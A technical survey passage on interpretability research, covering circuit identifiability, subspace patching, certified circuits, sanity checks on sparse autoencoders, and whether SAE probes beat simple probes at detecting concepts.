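Méloux and colleagues studied a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each that had learned XOR, which outputs 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. They found many different circuits inside it that computed XOR perfectly, and many of these had several valid interpretations. XOR can be built from simpler logical steps in more than one way. For example, a network could check that at least one input is 1 and that they are not both 1, or it could check separately for each of the two input combinations that should output 1. When the researchers instead started from two candidate algorithms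 and searched the network for them, they found perfect matches for both, each in several places.

The experiment shows that common tests can fail to single out one explanation, but not how often this happens in a large language model. The paper leaves open whether this failure matters. Someone who wants to predict or control a model may be satisfied with any explanation that lets them do so reliably, but a claim to have found the algorithm the model uses needs stricter criteria, or several kinds of evidence that together rule out the alternatives.

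### The dispute over subspace patching

A related argument concerns subspace patching, in which a researcher picks a direction in activation space and replaces the activation's component along it with the value from another prompt. In *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) warned that such a patch may change the output as expected by activating a "dormant" pathway that normally has no effect on the output, even if the model does not use that direction to represent the information being studied.

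Patching can produce the expected output by changing numbers that don't affect the output in normal use. For example, a small network might turn an input *x* into three numbers, (*x*, 0, *x*), then output twice the second number plus the third. The first number has no effect and the second is always zero, so the output always equals *x*. An input of 1 gives (1, 0, 1) and an input of 5 gives (5, 0, 5). If a researcher runs the network on 1 and patches in the value from 5 along a direction that combines the first two numbers equally, this adds 2 to each of them, giving (3, 2, 1). The output is then 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, the same as for an input of 5.

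Makelov and colleagues detect such cases by splitting a direction into a part that has no effect on the next layer and a part that does. If patching only the second part has a much weaker effect than patching the whole direction, they call the original result an illusion.

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, objected that this test rejects good explanations. In the tiny network, the third number does carry the signal. Patching it moves the output from 1 to 5, but patching only the part of that direction that the next layer reads moves the output to just 1.8, so the proposed definition classifies a genuine explanation as an illusion.

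This counterexample depends on how the vector is scaled. Splitting a direction leaves a shorter vector, and using it at that length gives the figure of 1.8. Wu and colleagues note that the original code rescaled the vector to length 1 and say that this would make the problem worse. But the rescaled patch gives (1, 1.6, 1.8), and the output is 2 × 1.6 + 1.8 = 5. The suspect direction also gives 5 after rescaling, so the rescaled test does not distinguish the two in this network.

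Wu and colleagues also doubted the evidence from GPT-2. In the IOI experiments, patches in the model's non-attention layers produced the predicted name in at most 4.2% of cases, which they considered a failure to find anything. Makelov and colleagues had instead relied on how much the patch reduced the margin between the names.

Both groups accept that a patch can work through a route that is normally inactive. Wu and colleagues regard this as a fact about the network worth discovering, and Makelov and colleagues do not reject subspace patching. The route may not matter to someone who only wants to control the model. But a claim that the model normally uses the patched direction needs further evidence, such as where the signal comes from and which later components use it.

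### Different circuits with the same mechanism

Two circuits that share few edges may still work in the same way. Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* with a copying task. Each prompt contained five unrelated words, a target word, ten more words, and the first five again, and the model had to produce the target. The researchers kept the task the same but varied how common the words were, using four frequency bands and a mixture. They ran ACDC three times in each of these five conditions on each of five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, which produced 75 circuits.

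In the largest model, circuits from the same frequency band overlapped by 0.39 on average, compared with 0.37 for circuits from different bands. The choice of words had a small but measurable effect on which edges ACDC selected, but most of the variation also appeared between repeated searches within one band.

The researchers tested whether edges found in only one condition mattered more in that condition. They started with the edges common to all five conditions and added those specific to one. In the largest model, this raised accuracy by 76 percentage points on the matching condition and by 73 points on the others. Across the five models, the gain on the other conditions was 81% to 97% of the gain on the matching one. Edges found in at least three of the five conditions together recovered at least 99% of circuit performance in every model except the smallest. Swapping activations between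 prompts from different bands worked as well as swapping them within a band.

To check that the test would not always report a shared mechanism, Bayat Makou and colleagues also trained small transformers to follow two rules: copying a word from the prompt and recalling a memorised answer. Separate ablations confirmed that the rules relied on different components in six of these models. In those six, edges specific to one rule gave no benefit on the other, and overlap fell from 0.79 within a rule to 0.21 between rules. The method can therefore detect different mechanisms, at least when they differ this much.

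This is good evidence that low overlap alone does not show that two circuits work differently. It may also explain part of the instability in the variance analysis. EAP-IG has the best average score on MIB, a benchmark of interpretability methods, but it recovered only 2% to 15% of the larger Pythia models' accuracy, while ACDC recovered 79% to 99% with circuits of the same size. Some of the disagreement between EAP circuits could come from searches that failed to capture the behaviour.

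However, the circuits were not fully interchangeable. In the largest model, circuits found with rare words reached 92% accuracy on common words, but circuits found with common words reached only 72% on rare ones. Bayat Makou and colleagues attribute this difference to the larger size of the rare-word circuits. When they repeated the main tests on subject-verb agreement, edges specific to one condition again helped in others, but the asymmetry mostly reversed.

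Changing word frequency is also a mild test, because there is no obvious reason for the model to use a different method. Changing the form of a sentence may matter more. Bayat Makou and colleagues cite work by Franco and others in which IOI circuits for individual prompts fell into families that depended on the template. That study did not test whether circuits from one family worked on another.

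Many studies score a circuit while keeping all the outgoing connections of its components, including connections that the search rejected. In the copying experiments, this raised the accuracy of the edges common to all conditions by 22 to 85 percentage points. A circuit may therefore seem to work on new prompts because the test has restored much of the model.

### Circuits with a stability guarantee

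Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Circuits*, address instability by building circuits only from components that are selected consistently. They run an existing discovery method 1,000 times, each time after deleting random examples from the dataset. The final circuit contains only the components selected in nearly every run. It leaves out those almost never selected, as well as those in between, about which the procedure makes no decision.

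Each decision comes with a mathematical guarantee. With 99.9% confidence, it would stay the same after any *r* additions, deletions or replacements in the dataset, where

$$r = \left\lfloor \frac{\log(1.5 - \tau)}{\log p} \right\rfloor$$

Here *p* is the chance of deleting each example, τ is the required level of agreement between runs, and the brackets mean rounding down. With *p* = 0.6 and τ = 0.95, the settings for most of their image experiments, the formula gives 1.17 before rounding, so the guarantee covers a single change. With *p* = 0.99 it would cover 59 changes, but each run would use only about 1% of the examples.

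On GPT-2 small, certified circuits matched the accuracy of ordinary EAP-IG circuits while using 13% of the model's edges instead of 30% for IOI, and 1% instead of 4% for Greater-Than. On a harder version of IOI, with prompts from a different distribution, certified circuits were 91% accurate, compared with 85% for ordinary ones. These comparisons use the circuit size at which each method scored best, and Anani and colleagues also tuned the certification settings for each language task. A user who had to choose the size and settings in advance might see a smaller gain.

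The full model scored only 79% on those harder prompts. A circuit that does better than the model may be a useful classifier, but it doesn't reproduce the model's mistakes. The gap is much wider for images. On one difficult set of photographs, the full network was right 7% of the time and the certified circuits were right 94% of the time. But each circuit was tested only on images of its own class, so a circuit that always answered with that class would have scored 100%.

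The guarantee is about repeatability, so a mistake that the discovery method makes on nearly every subset will be certified too. Certification also doesn't remove non-identifiability. If two circuits are equally good and the search always breaks the tie the same way, it will produce a perfectly stable circuit and never report the other.

### Settling the question for one circuit

For the IOI circuit, researchers could start by specifying what they claim, including which sentences the claim covers and whether the circuit is meant to explain why the model produces a name at all. The claim determines which ablation to use. They could then find a circuit for each sentence template separately and test every circuit on every template, keeping only that circuit's edges. Comparing the results with those of random circuits of the same size would show how much of any success comes from size alone.

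If the circuits found on each template worked about equally well on the others, differences in their edges would matter little. If each worked only on its own template while the full model handled them all, the model would probably be using several mechanisms, and the original circuit would describe at most some of them. Researchers would have to compare the circuit's answers with the model's on each prompt, including those the model gets wrong, because errors in opposite directions can cancel out in an average.

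Two circuits might still pass all these tests. Researchers would then need an intervention that distinguishes them, as with *A* and *B*. If nobody can find one, the evidence supports only a claim about what the circuits have in common.

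## Whether sparse autoencoders find what the model learned

Researchers can check a circuit against the full model's behaviour, but they have no such reference for an SAE's latents. Some have therefore planted known features in artificial data to see whether an SAE recovers them. Others have compared ordinary SAEs with ones that had little chance to learn anything about the model.

### Recovering planted features

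Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) began *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* with artificial data. They drew 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space to serve as the true features, then built each activation by adding about 20 of them at varying strengths. They trained four SAE designs on these activations, giving each SAE 3,200 latents with about 20 active at a time. These settings matched the data exactly, which no developer could arrange for a real model.

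The researchers counted a feature as recovered if some latent pointed in nearly the same direction, as measured by cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. When all features were equally common, the TopK design, which keeps a fixed number of latents on every token, recovered 99.9% of them. The other three designs (BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka) recovered almost none, although they explained about 67% of the variance in the activations. For BatchTopK, only 3 of the 3,200 features had a latent with a cosine similarity above 0.8.

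In a more realistic version, the most common features occurred about 20,000 times as often as the rarest. All four designs explained about 71% of the variance, but TopK recovered 43% of the features, while the other three recovered only 7% to 9%, nearly all of them among the most common. The most common 9% of features accounted for almost 60% of all occurrences, so an SAE could explain much of the variance without finding the rest. In the simpler version, frequency can't explain the failures. The SAEs must have found other sets of directions that rebuilt the activations fairly well, which is possible when 3,200 directions share only 100 dimensions.

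The artificial features occurred independently, whereas real concepts often occur together. Korznikov and colleagues expect co-occurrence to make recovery harder. They also ran the four designs on another group's synthetic benchmark with correlated features, and TopK again did best. Other methods may have the same difficulty as SAEs. *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (2026) describes a test with 5,000 underlying variables in which another method of learning directions also failed, and the directions it learned had a cosine similarity of only about 0.25 with the true ones.

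### Three partly random SAEs

For real activations, Korznikov and colleagues trained three deliberately weakened versions of each SAE on the same data as the ordinary version, mainly activations from layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B.

The Frozen Decoder gives every latent a random direction and never changes it, but the encoder still learns when each latent should be active. This tests whether an SAE needs meaningful directions to score well.

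The Frozen Encoder instead keeps its encoder weights random, so chance largely determines which texts activate each latent. The SAE learns only the activation thresholds and the decoder.

The Soft-Frozen Decoder starts with random directions and trains them, but each must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting direction, so it can turn by at most about 37 degrees. The idea came from watching an ordinary SAE train. After 5% of training, the SAE already explained 80% of the variance, compared with 86% at the end, and most of its directions were still close to where they had started.

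The researchers compared the versions on four measures. The first was explained variance. The second was automatic interpretation, scored by how often a language model correctly predicted from a latent's description whether a passage would activate it. The third was the accuracy of a probe that used a single latent, where guessing gives 0.5. The fourth was causal editing, in which they transferred some latent values from "Tokyo" to "Paris" and checked whether the model now placed Paris in Japan but still gave French as the language spoken there. The editing score averages success at changing the intended fact and at leaving the others unchanged.

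The best handicapped version scored 0.87 on interpretability against 0.90 for the ordinary SAE, 0.69 against 0.72 on probing, and 0.73 against 0.72 on editing. However, the best version was not the same one each time. These are the scores for the BatchTopK design with about 160 active latents:

| SAE | Explained variance | Probing with one latent | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
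| Soft-Frozen Decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Frozen Decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Frozen Encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

No single baseline matched the trained SAE on all three measures. Korznikov and colleagues made 30 comparisons each on explained variance, probing and editing, across two layers of Gemma and one of Llama 3 8B, with three training runs per SAE. The trained SAE was significantly better in all 30 comparisons on explained variance, 21 on probing and 20 on editing. The paper's summary that the baselines "match" trained SAEs is therefore too strong as a general description. It best fits the Soft-Frozen Decoder, which was significantly worse in only two of six comparisons on probing and in none on editing.

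But the Soft-Frozen Decoder is also the least random of the three. A direction *d* at the limit of its range can be written as

$$d = 0.8\,r + 0.6\,v$$

where *r* is its random starting point and *v* is any direction at right angles to *r*. The latent can thus have a cosine of 0.6 with something it has learned. Two random directions in Gemma's 2,304-dimensional activation space typically have a cosine of about 0.02. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that a given feature has essentially no chance of lying within 0.8 of any latent's starting point. That is correct, but a latent may not need to be so close to a feature to be useful. When they raised the limit to 0.95, which leaves room for a learned part of about 0.31, explained variance fell from 0.79 to 0.69. Editing fell only from 0.73 to 0.68, and probing from 0.66 to 0.64.

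The Frozen Decoder scored well on probing because its encoder is trained, and a probe uses only the strengths of the latents, which the encoder computes. The Frozen Encoder is a better control for probing. It scored 0.64, still well above guessing, partly because the probe can use the best of 73,728 random mixtures of the activation.

The editing test was informative at only one of the three sites. At the other two, the trained SAEs scored between 0.51 and 0.53 and the handicapped ones between 0.48 and 0.52. An edit that did nothing would score about 0.5, because it would preserve every other fact but fail to change the intended one.

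If a measure gives similar scores to trained and partly random SAEs, a high score doesn't show that an SAE has found the model's concepts, but the similarity doesn't mean that the latents are meaningless. Korznikov and colleagues likewise present their results as a criticism of how researchers evaluate SAEs, not as a verdict on SAEs themselves. They recommend training the three baselines alongside every new SAE design and reporting the gap between them on each measure separately.

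### SAEs trained on untrained networks

Researchers can also randomise the model instead of the SAE, much as earlier researchers did with saliency maps. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained TopK SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They made three untrained versions of each model: one with entirely random weights of the same overall size as the trained ones, one with random weights but the learned token embeddings, and one from before the original model's first training step. As a further control, they ran the trained model but replaced each token's embedding with new random numbers every time the token appeared.

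They sampled 100 latents from each SAE and had a language model describe them. The language model then used each description to judge whether marked tokens in a passage activated the latent. In the largest model, the AUC for this task was about the same for trained and untrained versions, while the control stayed close to 0.5. The gap between trained and untrained versions was wider in the smaller models.

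A simple argument shows why an SAE can find clear latents in an untrained network. Suppose the input to a layer is *x = Dz*, where *z* is a list of mostly zero strengths, such as which words are present, and *D* holds their directions. If the layer multiplies its input by a random matrix *W*, the result is

$$Wx = (WD)\,z$$

The directions have changed, but the list *z* is the same and still mostly zeros. An SAE could recover it, and a language model could describe its entries. Real layers do more than multiply by a matrix, and Heap and colleagues found signs in toy data that random networks may also add some sparsity. They did not determine which explanation matters more.

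Heap and colleagues did find a difference between trained and untrained models with another measurement, the entropy of each latent's activation across different tokens. A latent active on only one token has an entropy of 0, and one equally active on eight tokens has an entropy of 3 bits. Entropy rose from layer to layer in trained models, but was usually lower in untrained models and did not rise in the same way. The untrained models' latents therefore mostly detected one or a few particular tokens.

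SAE researchers made this point in reply. In the forum discussion *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE = dead salmon news?*, one commenter argued that the scores were similar because single-token latents are the easiest to describe. "Active on this word" is a simple hypothesis to test. Another comment quoted Anthropic's first SAE paper, from 2023, which included an experiment on a one-layer model with random weights. The team found many single-token latents there too but could make little sense of the others, and concluded that training had given the trained model a richer structure.

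Heap and colleagues largely agree. They say SAEs may well learn things from trained models that they can't learn from random ones, and object only to treating a high average interpretability score as evidence of this. The replies explain why the scores are similar for trained and random models, but they don't justify using the score this way. If the score favours latents for single words, a developer could raise it by building an SAE that finds fewer abstract concepts.

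### What an average score can hide

Both groups sampled latents at random without weighting them by how often each was active, the practice that Smith and colleagues criticised. The frequency-weighted score they recommend reporting as well is

$$\text{weighted score} = \frac{\sum_i p_i\,s_i}{\sum_i p_i}$$

where $s_i$ is the interpretability score of latent *i* and $p_i$ is the share of tokens on which it is active. Take the earlier example of 990 clear but rarely active latents and 10 obscure ones that are each active on half of all tokens. If the clear latents score 0.9 and the obscure ones 0.1, the ordinary average is 0.89 but the weighted score is only 0.23.

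The usual training objective does little to discourage very frequent latents. The L0 penalty depends on the total of all the frequencies and not on how they are spread. Ten latents that are each active on 2% of tokens cost the same as a single latent active on 20%. Smith and colleagues therefore added a term that grows with the square of the frequency, so that the penalty becomes proportional to

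$$\sum_i \left(p_i + \frac{p_i^2}{p_0}\right)$$

With $p_0$ at 0.1, the penalty is 0.24 in total for the ten rarer latents and 0.6 for the frequent one. The change removed most of the very frequent latents and made reconstruction slightly worse. Its effect on the weighted interpretability score was neutral to positive, so frequent latents were a flaw, but removing them did not greatly improve the SAEs.

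A latent can also have a clear description and still fail to be active where the description applies. The best-known cause is feature absorption. Suppose a model represents the word "lion" by adding a direction for "starts with L" to a direction for "lion". An SAE could use two latents to rebuild this. It could also learn a single "lion" latent whose direction already includes the part for "starts with L":

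$$d_{\text{lion}} \propto u_{L} + u_{\text{lion}}$$

Both solutions rebuild the activation perfectly, but the second uses one fewer latent and so has a lower sparsity penalty. In the second solution, the "starts with L" latent is active on "lamp" and "letter" but not on "lion". The examples that activate it most would all start with L, so an automatic description based on them would seem correct. Someone who used the latent to find words starting with L would miss "lion" without any warning.

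Absorption is different from finding structure in noise. In this example the SAE has learned both facts about "lion", but the training objective rewards combining them in a way that makes one latent unreliable. Matryoshka SAEs counter this by training nested groups of latents, each of which must reconstruct the activation using only its own latents. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that this reduced absorption in first-letter tests but gave no advantage on board-game models whose true features are known. Matryoshka SAEs were also among the three designs that recovered less than a tenth of the planted features in the more realistic synthetic test.

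### Disagreement between training runs

If a model had one definite set of features and SAEs could find it, two SAEs trained on the same activations should find the same set. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, tested this by training SAEs on the same data in the same order, varying only the random starting weights.

Latents have no fixed order, so Paulo and Belrose used an algorithm that pairs each latent in one SAE with exactly one in the other and maximizes the total similarity. They ran it separately on the encoder and decoder, and counted a latent as shared if both pairings gave it the same partner with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. In two SAEs with about 32,000 latents, trained on one layer of Pythia 160M, 42% of latents were shared. In SAEs with 131,000 latents, trained on Llama 3 8B, 30% were shared.

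Training more SAEs only slowly reduced the number of latents found in just one SAE. Among nine SAEs for the Pythia layer, about 35% of an SAE's latents had no match in any of the other eight. Many of these were easy to interpret. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description scored 0.87. Its closest counterpart in another SAE had an unrelated meaning. But on average, latents that appeared in more SAEs had better descriptions.

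These percentages depend on how the SAEs are designed and trained. Larger SAEs shared a smaller percentage of their latents, while longer training increased the percentage. SAEs with an older type of sparsity penalty shared more than TopK SAEs did, and earlier studies of smaller SAEs with that penalty had found that more than 90% of latents were shared. Paulo and Belrose doubt that absorption is the main cause of the disagreement between SAEs, partly because longer training affects the two differently.

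The results are evidence against the idea that an SAE lists the model's features, but also evidence that SAEs do more than fit noise. Random directions in a space with hundreds of dimensions almost never have a cosine similarity as high as 0.7, so chance can't explain why 42% of latents reappeared. The other latents could be different samples from a larger set of real features, or different ways of dividing up the same information. Paulo and Belrose favour treating an SAE as one of several useful ways to divide up the activations.

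Two latents with similar directions may still do different things, since they may be active on different inputs. *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (Li, 2026) tested this in two image models, DINOv2 and SigLIP. Li removed a latent's contribution and recorded how the model's output changed, then did the same with the matching latent from another SAE. A pair passed if the squared difference between the two changes was at most a quarter of the squared size of the first. In three settings with 2,560 pairs each, 12%, 41% and 70% of pairs passed. The lowest figure was for a middle layer of DINOv2 and the highest for a late layer with a smaller SAE.

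When Li used SAEs with frozen random directions as the second member of the pair, none of 3,200 pairs passed in any setting. This is a clear win for trained SAEs, but the control had little chance. At the layer where the latents are removed, the error for a pair is

$$1 + r^2 - 2rc\rho$$

where *c* is the cosine between the two directions, ρ measures how closely their activation patterns agree, and *r* is the ratio of their overall strengths. Even with the best possible *r*, the error can't fall below 1 − (*c*ρ)². To reach 0.25, *c* must be at least 0.87, and random directions almost never come so close to a learned one. The random SAEs also had more active latents and reconstructed the activations less accurately.

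Li ran a fairer control in two of the settings, training SAEs on random data with the same variances and correlations as the real activations. These SAEs learned their directions, but only one of 5,120 pairs passed. The shared latents therefore reflect something in the real activations beyond variances and correlations. They may still not reflect anything the image model learned, because SAEs trained on the activations of an untrained network could also share latents.

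### Tests that trained SAEs pass

Clearer evidence comes from tasks that a random network or a random SAE can't do nearly as well. Heap and colleagues cite two earlier examples. Anthropic's interpretability scores did distinguish a trained one-layer model from a random one. Karvonen and others found that SAEs extracted much more meaningful structure from a transformer trained on chess games than from one with random weights.

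Heap and colleagues suggest that their experiment gave a different result from the chess work because a rare word often stands for a rare concept, so an SAE can find a meaningful latent just by detecting the word. A useful chess concept, such as a knight attacking two pieces at once, may not be rare and doesn't correspond to a single item of input. This suggests testing SAEs on concepts that a model must work out from several words, since an untrained network would not already compute them.

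Trained SAEs also did better than random encoders with the same number of latents and the same sparsity. *Sparse Autoencoders Are a Shared Coordinate System for Symbolic Matching* (2026) used SAE latents to match items in areas such as formal mathematics and computer code, and tested the effect of replacing the trained encoder with a random one. Both versions had 131,072 latents and gave rare latents extra weight. The trained SAE was significantly better in 16 of 17 comparisons and tied in the other, which involved C# code. On formal mathematics it led by 0.10 to 0.55 in mean reciprocal rank, a score that is 1 if the correct match always comes first and 0.5 if it always comes second. The researchers had decided in advance to drop their main claim about SAEs if the random version scored within noise of the trained one on at least half of 16 comparisons.

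This result is harder to dismiss than a high interpretability score, because neither the number of latents nor their sparsity can explain the gap. But a trained SAE can also be compared with directions taken from the model's own weights. *The Signs Were Always There* (2026) describes a set of directions read from the unembedding matrix of Gemma 3 4B, the part of the model that turns its final activation into scores for the next token. On four probing datasets, this set achieved 92% to 100% of the trained SAE's above-chance accuracy, and it matched the SAE when the probe could use 50 directions. These directions are not random, because the model learned the matrix during training. An SAE can therefore reflect what a model has learned and still add little, on some tasks, to what researchers could read from the model's weights.

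## Whether sparse autoencoders detect concepts better than simple probes

An SAE's latents could be good inputs for a classifier even if they are only one of several ways to divide up a model's activations. A dense probe on Gemma 2 9B has about 3,500 weights, one for each number in an activation. With only 20 labelled texts to train on, it can fit the labels perfectly in countless ways, most of which will do badly on new texts. An SAE probe with 16 latents has only 16 weights and a constant. If a few of those latents represent the concept, the probe should need fewer examples and be less likely to learn accidental patterns.

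However, researchers have to pick the 16 latents out of perhaps 131,000 using the same 20 texts. With so few texts, some irrelevant latents will separate the two groups by luck, as in the sarcasm example. An SAE probe therefore avoids one kind of overfitting but risks another, and only experiments can show which matters more.

### An early advantage on one task

The first encouraging result came in October 2024 from Anthropic's *Using Dictionary Learning Features as Classifiers*, in which Bricken, Marcus and colleagues trained classifiers to separate harmful from harmless prompts about biological weapons. They used max-pooling, which takes each latent's highest activation anywhere in the prompt rather than its activation at the last token. On synthetic prompts, the SAE classifiers did about as well as classifiers trained on raw activations, or slightly better, but they did slightly worse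 on a dataset labelled "human".

The largest gap appeared on test prompts translated into languages such as Korean and Hebrew or encoded as strings of letters and digits, where the SAE classifier had an AUC of 0.96 and the raw classifier 0.90. The SAE in this comparison was trained mostly on biology data, and the raw classifier had no similar preparation.

The latents also exposed a flaw in the training data. One latent that the classifier counted as strong evidence of harmlessness was active on requests for academic formatting, such as a word count or italic headings, which happened to be more common in the harmless prompts. Bricken and colleagues added each of three formatting requests separately to 300 harmful prompts, and both classifiers rated almost all of the 900 new prompts harmless. For comparison, the team examined the individual activation dimensions with the largest weights in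 the raw classifier and found polite phrases such as "Thanks so much for your help!". Adding those phrases led the classifiers to make this mistake far less often.

The SAE revealed a weakness in both classifiers. But single dimensions of an activation rarely correspond to one concept, so they were a weak baseline. Bricken and colleagues presented the work as preliminary, comparing it to results shared at a lab meeting, and warned that SAEs add a lot of complexity for a small gain in accuracy.

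### A test on 113 datasets

Kantamneni and colleagues tested whether sparse autoencoders would detect concepts better than simple probes across many tasks. They used 113 datasets of yes-or-no questions, such as whether a name belongs to a basketball player, whether a tweet is happy, or whether one sentence follows logically from another. They trained on up to 1,024 examples per dataset and tested on an average of 1,945. Most experiments used the last token's activation at layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B.

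They gave the raw activations to five kinds of classifier:

- logistic regression, which is the ordinary dense probe
- logistic regression after compressing the activation to its main dimensions
- nearest neighbours, which copies the labels of the most similar training examples
- XGBoost, which combines many small decision trees
- a small neural network

The SAE probes used logistic regression on 16 or 128 latents, taken from SAEs with about 16,000, 131,000 and a million latents.

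The researchers hoped SAE probes would have an advantage in four harder conditions, though they did not expect one with plenty of clean data. They cut the training set to as few as two examples, varied the share of positive examples from 5% to 95%, and flipped up to half of the training labels. For eight datasets, they also changed the test texts, for example by translating them or replacing historical figures with cartoon characters.

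To judge the results they used a test they call the "quiver of arrows", in which each method is an arrow. It asks whether someone who already has the five baselines would gain anything by adding SAE probes. That person can't see the test results in advance, so they choose whichever method does best on a separate validation set and then have to live with its test score. Suppose the scores are as follows:

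| Method | Validation AUC | Test AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Dense probe | 0.90 | 0.89 |
| Decision trees | 0.88 | 0.87 |
| SAE probe | 0.91 | 0.86 |

Without the SAE probe, the researcher chooses the dense probe and scores 0.89 on the test. Adding the SAE probe lowers that score by 0.03, to 0.86, because the researcher chooses it instead. An SAE probe that scored 0.89 on validation and 0.92 on the test would have been better than either baseline, but its validation score would have been too low for anyone to choose it, and the result would stay at 0.89. Choosing by validation score prevents researchers from trying dozens of SAEs and reporting whichever happened to do best on the test.

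Under normal conditions, the procedure selected an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 datasets, and the average test score fell slightly. With scarce or unbalanced data, it selected SAE probes more often, for up to 40 datasets, but the average test score did not improve meaningfully at any setting.

The quiver test needs validation data that resemble the test data, but the two differ when the labels are wrong or the test texts have changed. For these two conditions, Kantamneni and colleagues compared one SAE probe directly with logistic regression, and the SAE probe did worse on average in both. The team found similar results on Llama 3.1 8B but did not repeat the changed-text tests on that model. Peng and colleagues note that AxBench, which covered 500 concepts, also ranked SAEs below several simpler detectors.

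Two details of the design could have made SAEs look worse. When methods tied on validation, the procedure chose an SAE probe. Ties were common with very few examples, because several methods had perfect scores, so the procedure sometimes picked SAE probes without evidence that they were better. Including several SAE probes in the quiver also made it more likely that the procedure would pick one that had done well by luck. These details can't fully explain the result, because the best baseline also beat the best SAE probe in a direct comparison that did not use the quiver. A third detail slightly favored SAEs, because the researchers used test results to choose the SAEs and the number of latents.

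### Using the whole text

The last token of a long text may not carry everything that matters. Because the SAE advantage Anthropic reported had depended on max-pooling, Kantamneni and colleagues tried it too. On a random sample of their datasets, SAE probes beat the baselines 2.2% of the time when they used only the last token, and beat last-token baselines 19.6% of the time when they used max-pooling.

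Anthropic had also max-pooled its raw activations, which is a poor way to use them. Suppose a concept is present when the sum of two activations is high. One text has two tokens with activations (3, −3) and (−3, 3), so the sum is 0 at both and the concept is absent. Another text has a single token with activations (2, 2), so the sum is 4 and the concept is present. Taking the maximum of each activation separately turns the first text into (3, 3), whose sum of 6 wrongly ranks it above the second. A latent that computes the sum before max-pooling gives the texts 0 and 4, which ranks them correctly.

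A fairer baseline has to learn which tokens to use. Kantamneni and colleagues built one with two learned lists of weights, *q* and *v*:

$$\text{score} = \sum_t a_t\,(v \cdot x_t), \qquad a_t = \frac{e^{q \cdot x_t}}{\sum_s e^{q \cdot x_s}}$$

Here $x_t$ is the activation at token *t*. The weights in *v* score each token for the concept, and those in *q* determine how much each token counts. If the concept scores at three tokens are 0, 4 and 0, their plain average is 1.3. A probe that has learned to give the middle token 80% of the weight returns 3.2.

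The SAE probes had a win rate of 19.6% when they read the whole text and the baselines read only the last token. When the baselines could also read the whole text, using attention-like pooling, the rate fell to 8.7%, so more than half of the apparent advantage had come from the unequal comparison. The sample contained at most 60 datasets, so 8.7% is only four or five wins.

A study from OpenAI had a more favourable result for SAEs. Tillman and Mossing (2025), in *Investigating task-specific prompts and sparse autoencoders for activation monitoring*, tested an SAE with about 512,000 latents on GPT-4o. The tasks were to detect harassment, violence, false answers to factual questions, and positive film reviews. Max-pooled SAE probes generally beat probes on the last token's raw activation, except on film reviews when there was little training data. Max-pooling made the raw probes worse, as the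 example above would suggest. But the comparison did not include attention pooling, so it leaves open the same question of whether SAEs would beat that stronger baseline.

Tillman and Mossing also tested what they call prompted probing, in which the researcher adds a question after the text, such as whether it contains violence, and trains an ordinary probe on the activation at the end. The question leads the model to gather the relevant information at that point. Prompted probing needed the fewest labelled examples and did about as well as the SAE probes when there were many, but it takes extra computation every time the monitor runs. They therefore recommend SAE probes mainly when that extra computation is impractical. They also mention that a much smaller model, fine-tuned on a different and larger dataset, matched or slightly beat their best methods at detecting harassment and violence.

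### A latent that worked only in English

One of the changed-text tests shows how an SAE probe can fail. In the "living room" task, the latent described as responding to mentions of living rooms had an AUC of 0.99 by itself on English sentences, but only 0.64 when Kantamneni and colleagues translated the test sentences into French. They then had a language model translate "living room" into 15 languages and measured the latent's activation on each version. It was most active on the English phrase and inactive on the French one.

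The latent did respond to living rooms, as described, but only in English text. The description left out this condition, which nobody reading only English examples would have noticed.

The team had first suspected that the SAE probes failed because they relied on latents with no real connection to the task. On three datasets where the probes had failed badly, they asked a language model to rank the top eight latents by the relevance of their descriptions, then removed the least relevant ones. This raised the AUC on changed texts by 0.024 and 0.052 on two datasets, far less than the probes had lost when the texts changed, and did not help on the third. In the living-room task, the latent ranked last, described as responding to scientific experiments, had the highest score of the eight on the French sentences, at 0.65, though its lead over the living-room latent was too small to mean much with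 300 test sentences.

Anthropic's classifier had performed well on translated text, so this weakness does not affect every SAE. Results from other teams suggest that the training languages matter. When Tillman and Mossing trained on English and tested on other languages, max-pooled SAE probes did worse than last-token probes that performed equally well in English. When they trained on single messages and tested on conversations, the two methods performed about equally well.

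### Finding mistakes in the data

SAEs looked more promising as a way to inspect a dataset. One of the 113 tasks uses CoLA, a collection of sentences labelled grammatical or ungrammatical. Kantamneni and colleagues found a latent that detected ungrammatical text with an AUC of 0.76. When they read the sentences where the latent and the labels differed, the labels often seemed to be wrong. For example, "An example of these substances be tobacco" was labelled grammatical.

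The researchers then had three language models label 1,000 of the sentences and treated the majority label as correct. By that standard, 25% of the original labels were wrong. CoLA's creators had found 13% in a similar check with human judges. On the mislabelled sentences, the single latent was more accurate than an SAE probe with 128 latents, and both beat logistic regression.

The latent's overall accuracy was about the same as that of the other methods, so its advantage on wrongly labelled sentences must have been offset by worse accuracy on correctly labelled ones. For example, if three quarters of the sentences are labelled correctly, one classifier might be right on 90% of those and 30% of the rest, while another is right on 80% and 60%. Both are right 75% of the time overall, but the second is better at finding wrong labels because it agrees less with labels in general.

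Logistic regression could also find the errors, so discovering that the labels were unreliable did not require an SAE. Kantamneni and colleagues looked at the sentences labelled grammatical that the ordinary probe most confidently classified as ungrammatical. Most of the top ones were clearly ungrammatical, including the sentence about tobacco. The latent still seems to have been better at correcting the labels.

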